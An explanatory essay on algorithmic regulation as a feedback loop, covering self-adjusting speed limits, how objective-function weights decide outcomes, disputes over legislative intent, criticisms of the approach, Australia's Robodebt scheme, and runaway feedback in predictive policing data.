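# Algorithmic regulation as an adaptive feedback loop: how it works, why its outputs can surprise legislators, and how a statute's purpose can be built in

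## What algorithmic regulation is and how it differs from a fixed rule

Algorithmic regulation uses a computer system to set standards, monitor conduct or enforce requirements. An algorithm is a coded procedure that turns input data into a desired output. The term covers fairly ordinary machinery, such as a roadside camera that issues speeding tickets. It also covers a more ambitious idea, almost absent from existing law, of a system that repeatedly measures whether a legal requirement is achieving its goal and then changes the requirement without a legislator or an official approving each change.

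A legislature enacts a statute, which often leaves details for an agency or a minister to fill in by writing regulations. Lawyers call this transfer of power delegation. Judges then apply statutes and regulations to particular disputes, and in common-law countries a higher court's ruling on the meaning of a statute binds the courts below it. For example, a traffic act might empower a transport ministry to set speed limits. The ministry issues a regulation that sets a limit of 80 km/h on a certain class of road, and a court decides whether a driver who did 95 on the way to a hospital has a defence.

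A speed limit of 80 km/h is a precise rule. Drivers can read it off a sign, and police need only a measuring device to enforce it. It is also a fixed rule, so it stays at 80 until a person with authority amends it, whatever the weather or the road's crash record. A duty to drive at a "reasonable speed" is an open standard. It adapts to conditions, but a driver may learn exactly what it required only afterwards, when an officer or a judge decides. A self-adjusting limit would be precise at any given moment and would still change with conditions, but no person would have chosen the number that applies at that moment.

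### O'Reilly's four features

Tim O'Reilly, the founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, popularised the term in 2013 in Beyond Transparency's *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, a chapter in a collection on open government data. He began with machines. A car's electronics regulate the mix of fuel and air in the engine, an autopilot keeps an aircraft on its heading, and a card company's software watches for fraud. O'Reilly found four features in all of them:

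1. a deep understanding of the outcome that people want;
2. real-time measurement of whether that outcome is coming about;
3. algorithms that make adjustments as new data arrive;
4. a periodic, deeper check on whether the algorithms themselves are correct and perform as expected.

Automatic adjustment cannot replace the periodic check. Adjustment keeps an engine at whatever mixture its makers specified, so somebody still has to ask whether that mixture is right.

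O'Reilly used central banks as an example from government. They have a known aim, report data on whether they are meeting it, and change interest rates or the money supply when they are not. In a later interview with Araya, *Tim O’Reilly talks algorithmic regulation*, he still described them as only the closest thing government seems to have to algorithmic regulation. That qualification is fair because, although a central bank runs a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system measures the result of its last action and uses it to choose the next, a committee of people makes each adjustment rather than a computer.

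O'Reilly also proposed separate roles for laws and regulations. "Laws should specify goals, rights, outcomes, authorities, and limits," he wrote in Beyond Transparency, and he thought laws written that broadly could stand for a long time. Regulations specify how to carry out the laws, and he wanted agencies to update them constantly, as programmers update code. He complained that officials usually keep enforcing rules without finding out whether the rules work, and sometimes without knowing where they came from. In one of his examples, colleagues told Gordon Bruce, a former chief information officer of Honolulu, that the changes he wanted were against the law. Bruce asked to see the law, then the regulation, and traced the objection to a policy set twenty years earlier. O'Reilly's proposal assumes that a legislature can state its goals clearly enough for a machine to pursue them, which critics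 dispute.

Measuring an outcome is different from adjusting a rule, and O'Reilly's examples do not always include both. In a later book chapter, O'Reilly relays the account of Diego Molano Vega, a former Colombian minister for information technology and communications, who had inherited a system of fines and three-year investigations over dropped telephone calls. Molano Vega replaced it with a requirement that phone companies refund customers for every dropped call. According to this account, the problem was solved after a year and $33 million in refunds. The refund rule is tied directly to the outcome, but it is still a fixed rule because it does not change until somebody amends it. In the same chapter, O'Reilly replaces his earlier term "algorithmic regulation" with "responsive regulation". He had told Araya that he regretted the older term because it gave people hostile to technology an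 easy target.

### Yeung's definition and three stages

Scholars of regulation commonly start from the definition in legal scholar Karen Yeung's *Algorithmic regulation* (2018), which describes decision-making systems that regulate a domain of activity to manage risk or alter behaviour. Such a system continually collects data from the domain and computes knowledge from them. Where necessary, it then refines its own operations, or prompts a person to refine them, to reach a goal that its operators specified beforehand.

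Algorithmic regulation descends from cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. Medina's *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* treats Project Cybersyn, the Chilean government's attempt in the early 1970s to manage the national economy with computers, as a historical form of it. A heating system has a dial to set the desired temperature, a thermometer to measure the actual temperature and a boiler to change it. Ulbricht and Yeung's *Algorithmic regulation* (2021) calls the corresponding parts of regulation standard setting, information gathering and monitoring, and intervention and sanctioning. The last stage is meant to bring behaviour back into line with the regulator's aim.

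Yeung distinguishes two designs at each stage. The behavioural standard may be fixed or adaptive. Monitoring may use historic data to react to what people have done, or predictions from inferred data to act before they do anything. The system may impose the response automatically or only recommend it to an official. Together, these choices give eight forms of algorithmic regulation.

A camera that tickets every car above 80 km/h applies a fixed standard to past conduct and acts automatically. The fraud screen that O'Reilly describes in *Beyond Transparency* only flags cases for people to investigate. After the Madoff and Stanford frauds, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began to run models that flag hedge funds whose returns clearly exceed those of funds with the same stated methods. Commission staff then investigate each case, and the prohibition on fraud does not change. Automation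 can still shift power. *Algorithmic governance* (Gritsenko and Wood, 2020) compares the governance of speeding, online disinformation and the sharing economy, and concludes that algorithms raise efficiency but narrow the discretion of those who govern, because designers make the important choices in advance.

The choice between a fixed and an adaptive standard matters most for a legislature. A computer applying a fixed standard may accuse the wrong person, but anyone can look up what the law required. When the standard is adaptive, the system produces the requirement as well. Martin Lodge and Andrea Mennicken, in their contribution to Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues' *Algorithmic Regulation* (2017), ask what separates algorithmic regulation from older forms of control. A large part of their answer is that the algorithm does much of the updating itself, in ways that outsiders cannot see.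 They are uneasy about the word "itself" because people choose the initial settings and the available information limits what the system can learn, so no such system starts out neutral.

Ulbricht and Yeung acknowledge that real cases do not always fit Yeung's categories. They discuss research on security agencies that screen airline passenger records and international bank transfers. A flag leads to closer questioning of the person, which falls somewhere between advice to an official and an automatic penalty. The agencies also do not always have a clear goal in advance, since what counts as "security" can shift as they work.

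### The dynamic speed limit

O'Reilly's 2013 chapter briefly imagines a speed limit that adjusts itself to traffic and weather. Nine years later Sandy Pentland, a professor at MIT, and Robert Mahari, then a student at MIT and Harvard Law School, set out what the text of such a law might contain. Pentland and Mahari (2022), in *Legal Dynamism*, propose that a law can be a dynamic object with performance goals, metrics for success and a means of adapting to its own results. A metric is a quantity that somebody actually measures in order to judge success. Their illustration has three parts:

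- Objective: to minimise road accidents on a given highway.
- Metrics: the number of accidents per day, and the average journey time.
- Permitted range: any speed limit from 70 to 100 km/h.

This text sets a range for the speed limit, not a single number that a driver could obey. Pentland and Mahari suggest that the limit might be higher when the road is less busy and on straight sections, and lower on a bend. Evidence about accidents would determine the limit within that range for each set of conditions, and the limit could change as more data came in.

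The illustration leaves out the method for calculating the next limit from the measurements, which could be anything from simple arithmetic to a large statistical model. It also leaves out how much weight to give journey time relative to accidents, which somebody would have to decide. If only accidents counted, and slower traffic proved safer, the limit would go to 70 and stay there. Counting journey time as well would favour a higher limit.

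A dynamic law differs from an open-ended one, although both avoid a fixed number. Under an open-ended law, the people subject to it must work out the details themselves, and they face a penalty if an authority later finds their answer inadequate. Pentland and Mahari give the example of the US Bank Secrecy Act, under which banks must report transactions over $5,000 that appear to involve illegal activity or that do not fit a customer's usual behaviour. A bank that reports too little risks sanctions, whereas the regulator bears the burden of excess reports, so banks report too much. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed similarly leaves drivers to guess what is reasonable and risk a penalty if they are wrong. A dynamic speed limit would remove the guesswork, provided that drivers received the current number in time.

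Pentland and Mahari propose a design cycle for the law that runs from setting goals and choosing metrics, through testing and adaptive design, to continuous auditing. They would like pilot launches in representative samples of communities that consent. The goals stay open to revision because a law can have effects that its makers did not think to measure. Rules against money laundering, for instance, can shut out people who depend on remittances. The scheme adds two things to O'Reilly's four features: a trial before launch and limits, agreed beforehand, on the changes the system may make.

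Pentland and Mahari use the speed limit as an illustration but concede that constant changes would confuse drivers. They propose an early pilot in the reporting of suspicious cryptocurrency transactions, where software could load an updated rule without anyone having to read it.

### A ladder of legal forms

Several forms of law lie between the 80 km/h sign and a statute that consists only of goals. An early comment on an internet discussion forum imagined a progression in which laws would include inequalities, then functions, feedback loops, statistical measures and learning mechanisms. In the final stage, voters or legislators would choose only the governing values, and a computer program would work out the detailed laws from them. A shorter version of this progression appears below, with invented speed limits.

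| Form | A speed limit in that form | What moves the number |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 80 km/h | An amendment |
| Formula | 100 km/h when dry, 80 km/h in rain | An outside condition |
| Feedback loop | 5 km/h lower for each weekly accident above a target, 5 km/h higher for each one below it | The measured results of the current limit |
| Learning system | A limit for each hour from a model that software refits to accident records every month | New data, through a relation that the software works out |
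| Values only | Legislators set the relative weight of deaths, injuries and delay | The system's own search for measures that score well |

Formulas are already common in law. Many countries tie pensions or tax thresholds to a price index, so the amounts change each year without a new vote. But these formulas don't include their own effects as an input. An indexed pension rises with prices whether or not pensioners are becoming poorer, and the wet-weather limit stays at 80 km/h even if cars keep skidding at 75.

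In a feedback loop, the effect of the last setting becomes the input for the next one. The loop in the table amounts to a line of arithmetic:

new limit = old limit − k × (accidents this week − target)

Here *k* is the gain, meaning how strongly the system changes its output in response to a given error. Suppose the target is two accidents a week, *k* is 5 km/h and the current limit is 90 km/h. A week with four accidents lowers the limit to 80, and a week with one accident then raises it to 85. If the following week has seven accidents, the formula gives 60, but a permitted range of 70 to 100 km/h would hold the limit at 70. Nobody can know next month's limit in advance, because it depends on accidents that haven't happened yet, but anyone with the accident count can check this week's limit by recomputing it.

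A learning system changes both the limit and the relation between measurement and limit. In machine learning, a computer derives such a relation from data instead of following instructions written by a programmer. In one branch, reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. On a highway, the actions would be speed limits, and the reward might rise as accidents and delays fell. A genetic algorithm searches for a solution by scoring many candidates, keeping the better ones, recombining them and adding random changes. It might begin with a hundred timetables of hourly speed limits, score each one in a traffic simulation and produce the next hundred from the best. With either method, a legislator could read the whole statute without finding the relation that produces the limit.

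On the top rung, legislators write only the objective function, a formula for scoring outcomes, and the system tries to make the score as high or as low as possible. The formula might be a weighted sum of deaths, injuries and hours of delay. The system would then be free to choose a speed limit, a toll, a lane closure or a measure nobody had proposed. The forum commenter would have applied this to many ordinary state and federal laws, but not to the constitution itself, and accepted that legislators who wanted to write amendments would need to be computer programmers. The commenter also called for a balance between exploration (trying something new in order to learn from it) and exploitation (sticking with what has worked so far). In law, exploration means that some people live for a time under a rule whose purpose is partly to gather information. Another participant objected that this sounded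 like a free market. The commenter replied that the idea was a running computer program, not merely feedback and learning with people as the components.

### What exists and what remains a proposal

Laws ordinarily use fixed numbers and formulas, but feedback loops exist too. Roads suit them because sensors can count vehicles and signs can show a new instruction within minutes. Some road authorities vary tolls or speed limits with measured traffic. Kitchin (2017) draws on fieldwork in a traffic control centre, where an intelligent transport system and its human controllers use real-time data to keep a network moving. Such a centre manages traffic from minute to minute within the existing law, which is a narrower task than revising the law in light of its results.

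Systems that continuously adapt to what people do are easier to find on private platforms than in legislation. O'Reilly, in Beyond Transparency, calls Google's search-quality algorithms its "regulations". When a user clicks on a search result and comes straight back to try another, the software counts a "short click", and enough short clicks push that result down the page. Google also asked tens of thousands of people to run searches and report whether they had found what they wanted, and it adjusted the algorithms when too many said no. Because the rankings are not law, Google can change them without a statute.

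In law, a learning system with the power to rewrite binding requirements is still mostly a proposal, and a statute that sets only values is a thought experiment. Official bodies have begun to recommend steps toward such systems. The International Transport Forum (ITF) advises governments to convert existing regulations into machine-readable code and to use algorithmic systems to regulate more dynamically, but its advice is not evidence that governments have done so. Pentland and Mahari's speed limit is also only a proposal, and its place on the ladder depends on how the limit would be adjusted, which they left open. With a published adjustment formula, it would be a feedback loop, which road engineers could build with existing equipment. If a model refitted to accident records chose the limit, it would be a learning system, and the only speeds the legislature had enacted would be 70 and 100.

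## Turning a statute's purpose into a measurable target

A computer can optimize for "safer roads" only after someone defines the phrase as a quantity it can calculate. This means identifying the purposes behind the enacted text and choosing metrics for them. Each metric is given a weight, which sets its importance relative to the others, and the objective function combines the weighted metrics into a single score. Legislators vote only on the text, unless they choose to include the purposes, metrics, weights and objective function in the bill.

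### From enacted words to a formula

Even reading the text takes some judgement. Under the US War Powers Resolution, the President must end certain uses of the armed forces within sixty days unless, among other things, Congress "has declared war". Congress declared war on Japan in 1941, so if a programmer coded those words literally, the condition would always be true and the sixty-day limit would never apply. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, uses the provision to show how much readers add to a statute's words. Readers take the phrase to mean a declaration made since the fighting began, because they understand that Congress was trying to stop presidents from using force without its approval.

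Consider an invented highway act with one operative sentence: "The minister shall set speed limits that reduce accidents without unduly lengthening journeys."

| Stage | In the invented act | Who would probably decide | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The sentence above | Legislators | What "unduly" means |
| Purposes | Safety and mobility | Ministry lawyers, or a court if someone sues | Whether noise and air pollution also count |
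| Metrics | Accidents per year, average minutes per trip | Ministry statisticians | Whether a dented bumper counts as much as a death |
| Weights | Minutes of travel that one accident is worth | Economists, or whoever drafts the software specification | The whole balance that "unduly" left vague |
| Objective function | (weight × accidents) + minutes | Programmers | The averaging period, the treatment of missing data |

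Unelected people choose the weight, which is the most political choice in the table. Pentland and Mahari recognize this problem and want public debate to settle both the goals and their relative importance. They also want public agreement on the metrics, since a metric can seem reasonable but fail to measure what the goal requires. For instance, the share of a population with access to banking may be high even though banks exclude almost everyone in one minority.

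Cuéllar and Huq argue in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation* (2022) that laws containing learning algorithms still depend on human judgement. People still choose the goals, the relevant data and the balance between competing values, but they do so earlier, at the design stage, and often out of sight. An official who resettles refugees today deals with particular families. Engineers designing a resettlement algorithm would have to make judgements without knowing who would arrive, and most would have little direct understanding of what refugees go through.

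### How the weight decides the speed limit

This example uses invented figures for the invented act. A driver covers 50 km at the speed limit, and the ministry wants to minimize (weight × accidents) + minutes. Bold marks the lowest score at each weight.

| Limit | Accidents a year | Minutes per trip | Score at weight 0.25 | Score at weight 1 | Score at weight 2 | Score at weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
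| 70 km/h | 10 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 52.9 | 62.9 | **82.9** |
| 80 km/h | 12 | 37.5 | 40.5 | 49.5 | **61.5** | 85.5 |
| 90 km/h | 16 | 33.3 | 37.3 | **49.3** | 65.3 | 97.3 |
| 100 km/h | 23 | 30.0 | **35.8** | 53.0 | 76.0 | 122.0 |

The road, the drivers and the accident records are the same in every column, so changing the weight alone can select any of the limits from 100 down to 70 km/h. The choice switches at the weight where two neighbouring limits have equal scores. Going from 90 to 80 km/h, for example, prevents four accidents and adds about 4.2 minutes. Dividing the minutes by the accidents gives a switching weight of about 1.04, above which 80 scores better. The other switches come at about 0.48 (from 100 to 90) and 2.7 (from 80 to 70). A ministry that picked a weight of 1 because it looked neutral would get 90 km/h by a margin of 0.2 of a minute, and raising the weight to 1.1 would give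 80.

A weight of 2 treats one more accident a year as being as bad as two more minutes on every trip. A legislature could debate that trade-off, but how much driving time it represents depends on the traffic. If 1,000 drivers make the trip each day, two minutes each adds up to about 12,000 hours a year. If 10,000 drivers make it, the total is about 120,000 hours. A single national weight would therefore value an accident at ten times as many hours of driving on the busier road. This difference, which nobody may have intended, results from measuring the average trip time instead of the total time that all drivers spend on the road.

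If the drafters dropped the weight and counted only accidents, the limit would stay at 70 km/h. In their commentary, Pentland and Mahari ask for a limit that minimises both accidents and average journey time, but no limit in the table does both, because every slower limit reduces accidents but lengthens the journey. The drafters could instead ask for the fewest accidents consistent with a trip of under 40 minutes, which gives 80 km/h, or under 35 minutes, which gives 90 km/h. Somebody would then have to choose the ceiling, which determines the trade-off between accidents and time just as the weight did.

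A fixed rule lets legislators avoid this choice. Suppose one member privately thinks an accident is worth 1.1 minutes per trip and another thinks it is worth 2.6. With these figures, both would vote for 80 km/h without having to mention a weight. If safer cars then halved the accidents at every speed, the first member would want 90 km/h and the second would still want 80. Under a fixed rule, they would have to debate the limit again. A self-adjusting rule would move to 90 or stay at 80 without a new debate, depending on the weight put in the formula years before.

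### Whether a legislature has one intention to translate

The two members in that example agreed on a law but not on its purpose. Lawyers have argued for about a century over whether a legislature can intend anything beyond the words it passes, and the answer affects where a programmer could look for a missing weight.

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle put the sceptical case in a 1992 article whose title calls Congress a "they", not an "it", and legislative intent an oxymoron. One of his arguments, which Doerfler sets out, is about the order of votes. Imagine three blocs of equal size that rank three speed limits:

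- Bloc A prefers 70 to 80, and 80 to 100.
- Bloc B prefers 80 to 100, and 100 to 70.
- Bloc C prefers 100 to 70, and 70 to 80, because it considers 80 too slow to be useful and too fast to be safe.

Two of the three blocs prefer 70 to 80, two prefer 80 to 100, and two prefer 100 to 70. Majority preference is therefore circular, which theorists call cycling. If the chamber votes on 70 against 80 and then on the winner against 100, it enacts 100. If it starts with 80 against 100 and then votes on the winner against 70, it enacts 70. Whoever sets the agenda can choose the law, so a court can learn little about the will of the majority from the result.

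Cycling may be rarer than this suggests. In *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent*, Tan (2024) relays a reply by the legal scholars Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey that when legislators' preferences fit on a single scale, such as conservative to liberal, no cycle occurs and the median legislator's position wins. They think voting records in Congress roughly fit such a scale. Preferences on a speed limit usually would too, since bloc C's ranking is unusual. If the only open question were the weight on accidents, and each member preferred weights closer to their own ideal, the chamber could settle on the median member's weight. But the median result does not generally hold for several weights at once, so an objective function that scored deaths, delay and pollution would bring back the agenda problem.

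Shepsle's other argument, that members who vote the same way may do so for different reasons, is a more serious problem here. In Doerfler's illustration, one legislator backs a policy because she expects it to work, while another backs it because it will work less well than the alternative and still provide political cover. Others may have traded their votes for support on an unrelated bill. The majority for the highway act could therefore include members whose weights range from 0.25 to 4, along with some who have never considered what the weight should be.

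In *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012), Richard Ekins answers that the sceptics have refuted the wrong theory. According to The New Rambler's *The Best of All Possible Congresses*, he thinks it is a mistake to look for a group's intention by adding up the intentions of its members. People who act together coordinate on a plan they have jointly accepted. Legislators share what Ekins calls a standing intention to change the law by considering proposals and voting on them under agreed procedures. For a particular law, according to Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?*, the members' joint intention is the proposal in front of them, and their private aims don't affect its content. Even those who vote no share the conditional intention that the bill should become law if enough of their colleagues support it.

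Under Ekins's theory, the legislature's intention is clear if the bill contains the weight. A legislature that passes a formula with a weight of 2 intends 2, even if no single member would have picked that number. The theory helps much less if the bill contains only the word "unduly". In *The Nature of Legislative Intent*, a review of Ekins's book, Brand accepts most of the argument but finds that it contributes little in cases that legislators did not foresee. Brand thinks that appealing to the legislature's intention in those cases is really just careful legal reasoning. If a lone ruler had not considered a case, one could at least guess an answer from the ruler's fairly consistent views, but the members of an assembly are more likely to disagree.

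Ekins holds that legislators choose means as well as ends, so a judge should not read a statute as permitting whatever means would best serve its ends. This is a problem for anyone who would extract a goal from an existing statute and hand it to a computer. By Ekins's standard, a speed-limit act passed to reduce accidents does not authorise a toll, no matter how many accidents the toll would prevent. A legislature could enact a broad goal and leave the means to a system, but it would have to choose to do so.

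Scholars also disagree about whether to look outside the bill. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit because its members have agreed to let the general counsel run the legal strategy. Doerfler argues that members of Congress have not similarly agreed to let a bill's sponsors speak for them, so he regards legislative intent as a useful fiction and says readers should ask what a single imaginary author of the text would have meant. Tan looks at British-style parliaments, where parties are strong and most members defer to a minister's account of a bill. In an Australian migration case called *Saeed*, a court held that common-law rules of fairness still applied where a statute had seemed to exclude them. Parliament then amended the act, and the minister told members that the statutory procedures would now apply universally. On Tan's theory, that explanation can count as parliament's intention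 because a majority went along with it. A minister who announced during the debate that an accident was worth two minutes would therefore have supplied the missing weight on Tan's theory, but on Doerfler's the weight would have to be in the bill.

Tan claims only that such an intention sometimes exists. *Inside Congress's Mind* (Manning, 2015) finds that schools of legal thought that agree on little else share the premise that Congress has no actual intention about the kind of hard issue that usually reaches a court. The choice of weight looks like such an issue. The safest way to find out the legislature's weight is to have the legislature enact one, because an enacted weight would count as authoritative under any of these theories.

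Enacting a weight can make a bill harder to pass, however. Robinson (2013), in *Deferring to Congressional Interpretations*, lists legislative compromise among the potential benefits of ambiguity in statutes, along with saving legislators' time and leaving room to adapt later. Members who would never agree on a number can all vote for "without unduly lengthening journeys", and each side can tell its supporters that it won. Replacing the phrase with a weight of 2 might lose the votes of both those who wanted 0.5 and those who wanted 4, and the bill might then fail.

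According to Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, the core problem for public bodies that rely on machine learning is that the software needs a precise objective, while politicians often do better by leaving conflicting aims unspoken. Its example is school grading in England in 2020. After the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic, the exam regulator moderated teachers' proposed grades with a statistical model that drew on each school's past results. The aim was to prevent grade inflation, but officials had not said so publicly in advance. Holding down grades school by school conflicted with fairness to individual pupils and was bound to harm those who had worked hardest to overcome a poor start. After protests, the government went back to the teachers' grades. Statisticians might have warned of the conflict earlier if they had known the aim.

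### Whether a formula exposes the conflict or buries it

Cuéllar and Huq see the same need for precision as an argument in favour of algorithms. Many learning systems minimise a cost function, which assigns a penalty to each error. To write one, an agency must be precise about what it wants. They argue that making this judgement explicitly gives the agency an opportunity to show the public its goals and how it trades them off. An agency running the highway formula would need a number for a term like "unduly" from the start, whereas an ordinary agency can leave the term undefined for years.

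Their argument holds better for some systems than for others. The cost function they describe penalises the gap between a prediction and the actual outcome. In a model that predicts accidents at each speed, this function measures only the accuracy of the forecast, so it can't be used to work out how many minutes of travel time an accident is worth. Somebody makes that value judgement when they use the forecast to choose a speed limit. In a system that screens bank transactions, however, the penalties can express a public choice, such as how many honest customers a bank may report in order to catch one money launderer. So can the reward in reinforcement learning, which Cuéllar and Huq imagine in a pollution standard that adjusts to the behaviour of companies and their customers. In all these cases, the public learns about the choice only if someone publishes it in a form that people can understand.

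Cuéllar and Huq think enacting the formula could also appeal to legislators because it would take away much of an agency's later discretion, and the agency may be slack or too close to the industry it regulates. But legislators would have to trust the people who wrote the code and supplied the data, and an industry could try to capture those people instead. Cuéllar and Huq also worry that a formula that keeps adapting could go on serving the priorities of a coalition that lost power long ago.

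In *Evgeny Morozov on the dangers of Algorithmic Regulation*, Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley's political ideas, believes that the whole approach hides conflict. He objects to O'Reilly's first requirement, a deep understanding of the desired outcome, because everybody wants health, education and security, and politics is largely about how to get them. People once argued openly over whether the market or the state should provide them. Framing the choice as one between static law and dynamic feedback hides that argument and leaves a "politics without politics" that treats disagreement as a shortage of data. One of his examples is Italy's *redditometro*, or income meter, which compares people's recorded spending with their declared income. It may catch ordinary tax evaders, but he calls such tools toothless against very rich families who use offshore schemes or get exemptions written into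 the law. He wants to know whom a system works for as well as whether it works.

Defenders can reply that Morozov is objecting to bad politics, not to feedback. A reader who commented on a repost of his essay made roughly that point, arguing that automatic processes are already everywhere and that citizens should insist on democratic control over how they develop. Pentland and Mahari's call for public debate about goals is a similar reply. The highway formula suggests that these replies succeed only in part. If the ministry publishes the weight, anyone can see that it has valued an accident at two minutes and can campaign for four, which is more than most statutes offer. But Morozov's criticism still holds on two points. First, the score adds injuries to minutes as if the same people bore both. Villagers beside the road may suffer many of the accidents while commuters from elsewhere save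 most of the time, and the published weight would not show this. Second, the formula could not select a railway or a bypass, because its designers gave it only four speed limits to choose from.

A related objection is that people may not agree on the goal. In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described "wicked problems", which have no definitive formulation because people disagree about what the problem is and what would count as solving it. In February 2014, in an exchange on Twitter, McCormick asked O'Reilly whether such problems escape his method, since it starts from an agreed outcome. O'Reilly answered that failing to solve every problem was no reason to ignore techniques "that work better for others". As a test case, McCormick then asked what the goal of algorithmic regulation would be for San Francisco's housing policies. Lower rents, more homes, protection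 for existing tenants and stable property values all have supporters, and a gain on one can be a loss on another. O'Reilly's reply is sensible for dropped telephone calls, which nearly everyone wants to reduce, but it narrows his proposal considerably, because a legislature spends much of its time on matters more like housing.

In *Should lawmakers use algorithms?* (2013), on her blog mathbabe, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil pointed out that Google's staff usually want their algorithm to work better, but the people who write laws may not. Lobbyists write much of financial regulation. She predicted that if they could put opaque algorithms into it, they would measure the wrong thing and optimise something that didn't threaten their clients' large bets. She would keep algorithms out of the law itself but let regulators use them to decide which cases to investigate.

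A lawyer replied in the comments that lobbyists already exploit their better knowledge of an industry, and asked why an algorithm would make that easier. He also thought a statute could safely refer to a calculation as long as people knew what they had to do. The highway formula gives O'Neil a partial answer to his question. A haulage lobby that wanted a limit of 100 km/h instead of 90 would only need to get one figure in a technical annex, the weight, lowered from 1 to 0.4. It would never have to defend a higher speed limit, or seven more accidents a year, in public. But a journalist who knew where to look could find one changed figure more easily than a loophole spread over several hundred pages. Much depends on whether the weight has to appear in the bill or can be kept in a contractor's files.

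### Robodebt: a wrong translation with no learning involved

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It went wrong even though parliament had written the statute precisely. The failure came entirely from how officials turned the statute into a calculation, since the scheme used no machine learning and did not adjust any rule.

For the main working-age benefits, the law made each payment depend on the person's income in that fortnight. The tax office recorded income over longer periods, often a whole year. When its records did not match the welfare department's, the department asked the person to explain the difference, usually online. If the person did not reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes years old, the software divided the income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average. Department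 staff had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves, for example by asking employers for pay records.

In an invented example, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights. The full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. She is entitled to $500 in each of those 13 fortnights, or $6,500 in all. The software instead averages her earnings over the year, to $1,000 a fortnight. At that income her benefit would have been $50, so the software finds an overpayment of $450 a fortnight and bills her $5,850, although she owes nothing. The calculation would be reliable only for people with steady earnings, and many people claim benefits because their work is irregular.

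In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way was not valid. In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action and found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of that from about 381,000 of them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised that averaging income did not accord with the legislation. The Commission found that the proposal still went to Cabinet with no mention of averaging and no warning that it needed a change in the law. Parliament had already chosen fortnightly income as the measure, but officials replaced it with one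 they could easily get from the tax office. The Commission recommended that departments using automated decisions explain the process in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts check the underlying rules and algorithms.

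## What the system measures and how people respond to it

Robodebt's annual income figures could be accurate without showing what someone earned in a particular fortnight. A self-adjusting rule can have the same problem in every cycle of its feedback loop, because it acts on recorded data, which may leave out much of what the legislators cared about. The rule's actions also change the data it receives next, as do people who know what it measures.

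### What each source of data misses

The invented highway act needs a count of accidents. Roadside sensors can measure traffic all day, but only where they are installed. Reports depend on people making them, so two drivers who settle a dented door in cash may never report the accident. Inspectors see only the places they visit, on the day they visit. Records from another office, such as insurance claims or hospital admissions, cover what that office needed for its own work.

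Researchers have studied these gaps most closely in crime data, and *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) collects several measurements. According to a US survey of crime victims covering 1973 to 2005, the police heard about only 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes. Policing also changes the size of the gap. Across 26 large American cities, a 10% increase in officers per head was associated with a 1.54% increase in the rate at which people reported household thefts. In New York, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, after the police changed their enforcement strategy. A system that treated arrests as a measure of drug use would have recorded a twenty-one-fold rise. Conversely, after police officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls, which could look like a fall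 in crime.

An otherwise accurate report can list the wrong location. Burbank, California, adopted PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will happen. Officers complained that it sometimes sent them to a police station because of a surge in reports there.

A model used in Bristol, England, became much less useful after the police stopped feeding it the city council's records. The council and Avon and Somerset Police had built a database on close to half a million people, and a police data scientist used it to score children's risk of sexual exploitation. According to Wilding and Burgess in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, the police then wanted one model for all five council areas in their region. Talks about sharing data with the other councils stalled, so the police dropped Bristol's council records and used only their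 own. The police records covered victims and perpetrators of crime but left out many of the social factors that the model had relied on. Council staff then found that children they considered vulnerable were missing from the results. One wrote that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring below people who had committed burglaries. The council had stopped using the model by June 2023.

Gary Davies, who led the council's side of the project, says staff never relied on the scores, so the harm may have been small. But outside reviewers could not find the source code or the list of variables, which makes his claim hard to check.

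The same police force still uses a model to predict who will offend. In its latest audit data, the model identified one in three of the people who went on to offend, and one in four of the people it flagged did not offend. Neither figure can be worked out from the other, so an agency that published only the success rate among flagged people would hide the two-thirds of offenders the model missed. Since the police can check predictions only against offences they know about, the true number missed is probably larger.

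### When a system sees only its own results

Missing data do more damage when the system's last decision determined what data it could collect. Imagine two districts with equal crime, where police happen to have recorded 11 incidents in the first and 10 in the second. Each day they send their only patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, and the patrol records one incident wherever it goes. After 30 days, the first district has 41 recorded incidents and the second still has 10.

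The records now suggest four times as much crime in the first district. Nobody has entered a false report, and an auditor who compared forecasts with results would see that the patrol found crime in the predicted place on all 30 days. But the auditor would have no evidence about the second district, because the patrol never went there.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a less rigid version in which the patrol goes to each district with a probability equal to its share of the records. They model it as an urn, which for the two districts above would start with 11 red balls and 10 black ones. Each day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If they find an incident, they add another ball of the same colour.

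If crime is equal in both districts, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random level, and more data do not bring it closer to the true share of 50%. That level follows a beta distribution, a standard probability curve for quantities between 0 and 1, whose shape here depends only on the starting numbers of balls. With 11 and 10 balls at the start, the first district would end up with between 42% and 63% of patrols in about two-thirds of runs. With one ball of each colour at the start, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

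The result is more extreme when crime rates differ between the two areas. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding an incident in one area and an 11% chance in the other, all patrols end up in the second area in the long run. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send 52.4% of them there.

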